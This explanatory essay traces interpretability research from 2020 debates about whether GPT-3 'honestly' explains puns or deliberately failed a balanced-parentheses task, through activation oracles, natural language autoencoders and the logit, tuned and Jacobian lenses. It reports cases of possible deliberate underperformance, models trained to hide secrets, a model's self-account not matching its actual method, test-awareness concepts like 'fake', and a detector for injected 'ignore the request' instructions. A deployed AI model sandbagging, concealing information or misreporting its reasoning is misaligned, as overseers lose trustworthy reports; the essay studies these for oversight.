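Even a correct answer leaves open how the model produced it. abramdemski (2020) raised this point in *How "honest" is GPT-3?* on 8 July, after reading a conversation in which Gwern had asked GPT-3 for a story full of cat puns and got one with none. When Gwern asked for its favourite, the model chose the line "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and explained that "fish" can be replaced with "cats". Gwern objected that the two words sound nothing alike, and the model gave another explanation that made no more sense.

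Demski wanted to know whether these explanations had anything to do with why the model had written those lines. He set out three possibilities, from the least impressive to the most:

1. GPT-3 is bad at making puns and bad at explaining them, and the two abilities share nothing. "Honest" then has no real meaning for it.
2. It draws on one poor understanding of puns for both tasks, and its explanations are as honest as that understanding allows.
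3. It understands puns better than it shows, and explains them badly because it is imitating people who explain them badly.

He guessed that the first possibility was correct. He proposed training GPT-3 further only on making puns, until it improved, and then checking whether its explanations of puns had improved too. If they had, the two tasks would probably share a model of how puns work, which would count against the first possibility. This result wouldn't distinguish between the other two, because a model that misleads people also draws on what it understands.

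Demski also suggested having GPT-3 explain other people's puns, a test that needed only samples. Fluent explanations would point to the first possibility, since the model would be explaining puns much better than it made them. Gwern tried this with a prompt that began with worked examples, and reported that GPT-3 "fails abysmally". In one joke, the television channel Adult Swim called its shops "Brick and Morty". One completion mentioned both halves of the joke, the series *Rick and Morty* and brick-and-mortar shops, but then explained the pun as being about a shop and a brick in a building.

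Gwern concluded that GPT-3 doesn't understand puns and so cannot explain them, "honestly or not". This is in tension with his own rule, although he had a specific reason to expect failure, since tokens hide how words sound. All three of Demski's possibilities predict bad explanations, so the result doesn't show which is right. Donald Hobson offered a version of the third: most text labelled as an AI's words came from weaker AIs, so GPT-3 might be imitating their nonsense. Gwern replied that he had noticed no difference in quality when prompts mentioned an AI.

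### The $1,000 bounty

Later that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, raised a closely related question. Arthur Breitman had used AI Dungeon to write a scene in which a teacher shows a student called John how to recognise balanced parentheses, where every opening bracket has a matching closing one. John kept getting it wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 might be unable to do the task, or might be able to do it but have predicted that John couldn't. He offered OpenAI $1,000 to show definitively whether GPT-3 had deliberately failed in that run. Showing that it also failed under every other prompt would not earn the money. He expected no one to claim it, and no one did so in the thread. His larger request was for OpenAI to make runs reproducible and develop better tools for seeing inside its models.

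Many commenters thought "deliberately" was the wrong word, because GPT-3 predicts text and so continues a prompt about a struggling student by portraying one. Breitman himself took this view. One commenter added that real pretence would mean writing a *less* likely continuation for the sake of some other goal. Another distinguished a boring version of the claim, that the model matches its context and not every context brings out everything it can do, from an interesting version, that it works out the right answer and uses it to decide what John would get wrong.

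Some evidence suggested that GPT-3 could do the task. One user tried a different prompt and got correct verdicts on four short strings at the first attempt, which would happen one time in 16 by guessing. Another tried mathematicians, calculators and a simulated Python program in AI Dungeon and mostly failed. A third commenter counted John's answers and found 18 of 32 correct, close to chance. If the model had been working out each answer and reversing it, John should have scored well below chance, although a model imitating a student who guesses would also score about half.

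One commenter thought the matter easy to test through OpenAI's interface:

1. Write one prompt with a clever character and another with a dull one.
2. Ask both the same question.
3. Compare the probability that GPT-3 gives to the correct answer in each case.
4. Repeat with harder questions and plot the gap.

A higher probability under the clever character would show that the model can do better than it does when playing the dull one, so anyone who tested only the dull character would underestimate the model. But the boring and interesting versions both predict such a gap, so it cannot show whether the right answer was ever present during the dull run. Another suggestion was to look for a prompt that makes GPT-3 answer true-or-false questions wrongly far more often than chance, because being reliably wrong requires information about what is right. That would be stronger evidence, but about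 the new prompt rather than John's lesson. Somebody would have to look inside the model to settle what happened in that lesson, and one commenter gave a 99% probability that nobody could.

### From the GPT-N agenda to models that read activations

*Using GPT-N to Solve Interpretability of Neural Networks*, by Logan Riggs and the forum user Gurkenglas, proposed training a network with an added penalty that encourages its neurons to form modules, groups with strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. A second GPT would then describe each module in plain English, which might reveal a mesa-optimizer. Riggs and Gurkenglas reasoned that people can understand small networks given enough time, and that a modular network is a collection of small networks. GPT-3 could already turn comments into code, and they didn't expect the reverse to be fundamentally harder. They expected the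 penalty to make the network somewhat less capable. A commenter pointed out that the second GPT would need to have learned to rate a true description of a module above an arbitrary one. Ordinary text contains very few examples of networks paired with correct descriptions, so it is hard to see where the GPT would learn this.

In 2023 OpenAI tried something similar without the modular training. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. Each explanation's score measured how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. Over 1,000 explanations (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The explanations also didn't cover how a neuron affects the rest of the network, only what activates it.

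Later methods train the explaining model for the job. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training questions had known answers, such as which words came just before the activations. They then tested it on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

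Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong without expressing doubt. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the confidence such a model states in words barely predicts whether it is right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it adds little to reading the text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles in which further training created blind spots for particular concepts. Gwern's rule therefore applies to the oracle too, since a concept it fails to mention may still be in the activations.

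Natural language autoencoders remove the need for questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

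This helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers investigated and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They also tested a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse and fed the difference back into the model, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

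The descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title, that a description can be good enough to pick out the right activation without explaining what the model is doing with it. If applied to John's lesson, a tool like this might have found signs that the model had the right answer, but not the definitive proof that Yudkowsky asked for.

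### Can a model report how it works?

Demski's question now has a clear answer in at least one case. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to follow Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

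This resembles Demski's first possibility, in which explaining and doing are separate abilities, except that here the model is good at both. He had treated that separation as a sign of a weak model, but it evidently also occurs in a much stronger one. Nothing suggests that Haiku was hiding its method. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors. *Regarding GPT-3's faculties* (2020), a blog post from the same month as Demski's, had made the related point that GPT-3 kept no record of where its knowledge came from and could only make an educated guess.

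Other results are more encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes detect and name it. They also cite Li and colleagues, who trained models to explain parts of their own computation and found that a model explains itself better than a different model can. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own states, but the addition case shows that they don't always use it when asked. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also puts its oversight questions to an activation oracle that reads every layer of the model under study, so researchers don't have to rely on the model's own account.

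## The logit lens (August 2020)

In August 2020, the forum user nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a way of putting a language model's activations into words, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method applies the step that turns GPT-2's last-layer output into a prediction to the outputs of the middle layers. It is named after logits, the raw scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens takes much less compute than activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which need a second model trained to describe the first one's activations.

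### How the method works

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Inside the model, each position in the text is a vector of 1,600 numbers. One matrix, W, has a row of 1,600 numbers for every token, and GPT-2 uses it both on the way in and on the way out:

1. The model looks up the input token's row in W. (It also adds information about the token's position, which the post leaves aside.)
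2. Each of the 48 layers adds something to this vector through its residual connections.
3. The model normalises the final vector, which brings its numbers to a standard average and size, and multiplies it by W. The result is a logit for each token, which is higher the better the vector matches that token's row.
4. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities.

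The logit lens takes the vector *h* from a middle layer and goes straight to step 3:

lens(*h*) = softmax(W · norm(*h*))

The normalisation therefore comes after the middle layer and before W. GPT-2 normally follows it with a learned rescaling of each number, and nostalgebraist took his vectors from just before that rescaling.

A toy model with two-number vectors and no normalisation shows what the lens does. Suppose that the vocabulary is "cat" (2, 0), "dog" (0, 2) and "the" (−1, −1). At the first layer the vector is (0.2, 0.1). Multiplying it by each token's row gives logits of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, and softmax turns these into the probabilities in the top row:

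| Layer | Vector | cat | dog | the | KL(final ‖ layer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Second | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Final | (0.4, 2.0) | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in nats. KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. KL(P ‖ Q) multiplies each outcome's probability under P by ln(P/Q) and adds up the results. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

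Now suppose the second layer rotated its vector a quarter-turn clockwise, to (1.0, −0.5), and the third layer rotated it back before continuing. The model's output would be the same and no information would be lost, but the lens would give "cat" a probability of 0.88. So the lens only works if the middle layers happen to use roughly the same directions as the last one.

### What the layers of GPT-2 showed

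In GPT-2 they mostly did. When nostalgebraist ran the model on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or tone, and after those came better ones. Not every phase appeared every time. Some of the wrong guesses were quite sensible:

- After "GPT-3, an", the lens showed "enormous" and "massive".
- After "an aut", it showed "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive".
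- After "model with 175", it showed "million", and the model ended up predicting a comma. The right answer was "billion".

By the middle of the network, the token that the model would finally choose was usually already near the top of the ranking.

He gave two reasons why this works. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector as it is, so directions tend to keep their meaning unless there is a reason to change them. Weight decay, a part of training that penalises the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one. For example, a single change of size 10 adds a penalty of 100, while ten changes of size 1 add a total penalty of only 10.

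This predicts gradual change, and he expected the early layers to look like the input and the late ones like the output. Using W to decode the vector that enters the network gives the input token itself. But after the first layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, and the input token seemed to vanish. He speculated that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately converting each token into a guess about the next one and then refining the guess.

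### What the commenters corrected

The commenter Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence isn't a distance. It depends on the order of the two distributions. In the toy example, KL(final ‖ first) is 0.86 but KL(first ‖ final) is about 1.74. It also allows a detour through a third distribution to be shorter than the direct route. A steep drop after one layer therefore doesn't mean the vector has moved most of the way to its final value.

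The commenters Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested measuring from the input instead. KL(input ‖ layer) roughly measures how improbable each layer makes the input token. In an addendum, nostalgebraist reported that the jump remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the network had not scrambled them completely. He guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens in particular, but "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved even at their first appearance.

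Another commenter found the jump unsurprising. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends on only one token, and the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context, so the prediction should improve sharply. This is a good argument, but some of the jump probably comes from GPT-2's use of the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. As a result, the starting vector decodes to a confident prediction that the input token will repeat. That prediction is nearly always wrong, so almost any change would look like a big improvement.

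As a more direct test, Hubinger proposed training a linear model to recover the input token from the activations at each layer, then comparing its weights with W. This would show whether the input survives indirectly, through the guess it led to, or in directions that matter little for the output. The post's author liked the idea but doubted that GPT-2 had such directions to spare, since it has to fit 50,000 tokens into 1,600 numbers. He thought the model might temporarily use the directions of tokens that are nearly impossible in the current context, then clear them before the output. He also expected it to use a very large set of almost perpendicular directions, the superposition idea from "Zoom In".

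One comment connected the lens with myopia. Training every layer to predict the next token as well as it can would leave little room to hide data for later use. The commenter expected such a model to perform very poorly but did not expect it to develop inner optimizers.

### How "plasma" comes back

In the post's oddest example, the first sentence of the text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and went on to mention a state of matter, and the second broke off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. If the model discards its input, it is unclear how it copies a rare word from earlier in the text.

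Researchers at Anthropic later described a mechanism that can do this. It uses two attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The position of the first "plasma" now carries a note that "say" preceded it.
2. At the second "say", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, looks for an earlier position with a note that matches the current token. It finds "plasma" and raises that token's logit.

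For this to work, the first "plasma" has to remain at its own position in some form that the induction head can read. W doesn't have to turn that form into the word "plasma", so the token can be available even when it is missing from the lens's top guesses. The mechanism doesn't explain why the copy appeared as late as it did. But an induction head needs the output of an earlier head, which fits the post's observation that only the upper half of the network picked up the pattern when a text repeated itself over and over.

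### An earlier version for BERT

A commenter later pointed out that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, January 2020) had introduced essentially the same technique. The paper applied it to BERT, which learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. BERT's output layer had only received vectors from the last layer, but when it was given vectors from earlier layers, it reproduced the input sentence, with more than 80% of tokens correct at the middle layers of most of the models tested.

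GPT-2 showed almost the opposite pattern, probably because the two models were trained on different tasks. BERT is trained to predict the word that belongs at each position, which for unmasked text is the word already there, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the next token.

The BERT results are also evidence against explaining the lens by residual connections alone. BERT-large has the same connections and the same kind of normalisation as the smaller BERT-base, but the method worked much worse on it, especially in the early layers. Kao and colleagues did not determine the cause. They did make use of the similarity between layers by duplicating some of them before further training, which raised scores by about one point on a question-answering benchmark.

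### Where the lens failed, and the tuned lens

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook in which he tried the lens on more models. The lens failed on the GPT-Neo family, even though those models also have residual connections. Residual connections therefore make a shared set of directions possible but don't guarantee it. He got somewhat better results by keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers before it.

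Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found more failures of the logit lens. Even with the last layer kept, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top guess was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. The finding that the input vanishes at once therefore applied to GPT-2, not to language models in general.

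They also measured bias, the lens's tendency to give some tokens too much probability on average over many texts. The bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of the GPT-Neo model, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. With a bias this large, a change in the prediction from one layer to the next may come from the lens rather than from the model's computation.

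Their diagnosis starts from what the lens leaves out. The model's real output is W · norm(*h* + everything that the later layers add), and the logit lens sets the addition to zero. But later layers may add something similar every time, and directions may drift from layer to layer, as in the quarter-turn above. The tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(A*h* + *b*)

Each layer has its own matrix *A*, which can turn the directions back, and its own vector *b*, which substitutes for the average addition. In the toy example, *A* would be a quarter-turn anticlockwise, and the lens would output "dog" again.

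Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and *b* to minimise KL(final output ‖ lens output). The target is the model's prediction rather than the actual next token, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that aren't reflected in the model's output. Training took 250 steps, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens on every model family tested, with much less bias.

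A lens that predicts well might still rely on information that the model ignores, so they ran two causal tests:

- They found the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removed each one from the model's own activations. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). None mattered to the lens and not to the model.
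- They replaced the ten most important directions with values from a different text and checked whether the lens and the model's output changed in the same way. Agreement rose in later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues tried to apply the tuned lens to security by detecting prompts that contain an attacker's instruction to ignore the user's request. Their detector used the way the lens's predictions changed across layers, and it was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method, which checked whether the activations at one middle layer looked unusual, did about as well on those five and clearly worse on only one of the nine.

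### The Jacobian lens

Researchers still use the plain logit lens. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions to answer from several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long input, the right answer appeared about as early as usual but took more layers to become final. The forum posts that cite *interpreting GPT* include *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (October 2025), about models trained to conceal a fact, and *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), about models that reason in vectors instead of words.

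The most ambitious successor came from Anthropic in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the concepts a model is using in its reasoning, whether or not it is about to say them. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies *h* by a matrix J before the normalisation. To compute J, they work out how a tiny change in the activation changes the final vectors at this position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The lens therefore shows which tokens the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say at that position or later. If J leaves *h* unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

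They compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out that the fourth planet from the sun is Mars before it could name the planet's colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave only fragments of words in the lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the network and did not show "Mars".

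| Lens | Before normalising | Finding hidden intermediate concepts | Matching the model's next-token prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | *h* | Second | Second through most of the network |
| Tuned | A*h* + *b* | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian | J*h* | Best on all six sets of prompts | Worst through most of the network |

The tuned lens does badly in the third column because it learned to do well in the fourth. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, a regression learns what usually follows from a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to reach. A tiny nudge doesn't set off that further processing, so its effects stay closer to what the vector contains now. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from *b*,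 which is the same for every input, so its good early predictions mostly reflected how common each token is.

The reviewer suggests an explanation for why a concept in the middle of a network would be related to the token that names it. Many parts of a model need to read and write the same concept, so they need to use the same direction for it. Any direction would work, but the model also uses the concept to output the token that names it, and this may pull the shared direction towards the token's own. In the reviewer's example, a model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name "Michael Jordan", before the text shows whether sport will be relevant.

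### What vocabulary-based reading misses

In 2020 nostalgebraist warned that activations probably contain information that scores over tokens cannot show. Gurnee and colleagues later found that the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can express, which they call its J-space component, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. But this small part has a large effect on what the model reports. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced its choice with another inside the network. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the J-space part of the concept, compared with 5% when they changed only the rest.

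The readings can be relevant to safety. When Anthropic tested models for misbehaviour, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could make a model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. Well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, and a concept without a single-token name may not show up clearly.

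*Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* (2026) ran into this second limit. It applied the J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to find out which procedure the model followed. When the model had to find the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" appeared in the middle layers, which suggested that it multiplied the numbers and divided by their greatest common divisor. The researchers tested this by changing the model's internal value for the divisor of 27 and 90 from 9 to 3. The answer changed from 270 to 810, as expected if the model used this procedure. However, the J-lens direction for "gcd" itself had no causal effect, and the researchers had to find the divisor's value by another method. An automated search for more such tokens found few, which they attributed to the one-token limit.

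The J-lens may also not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The main test was recovering the model's own next token, which Anthropic had already found to be the J-lens's weak point. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, where it should have an advantage. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. The post also includes a warning about scoring that applies to all these lenses. One altered J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses were only commas, spaces and similar filler.

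*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used the original logit lens in a stricter test of whether a model still works when it keeps only the readable part of its vectors. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many steps, passing vectors from each step to the next. If those vectors are counted as unreadable, the model does 28.6 times as much sequential computation between readable points as the ordinary Gemma model. The team read the vectors with the logit lens and discarded everything except the top tokens. The model kept most of its performance, and counting the vectors as readable cut the ratio to 1.1. The 2020 post had shown that some of what a layer holds is readable, and this experiment showed that the readable part was nearly all the model needed from one step to the next. It did not test the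 layers within a step.

Reading the vectors still doesn't reveal how the model gets from one to the next. The team's forum post, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), describes asking the model to say how many perfect squares lie between 400 and 800 and then list them. The model wrote a wrong number, listed the squares, then went back and corrected the number. Because any token in the block can influence any other, the team considers DiffusionGemma's reasoning harder to follow than an ordinary language model's, though its intermediate states are about as readable.
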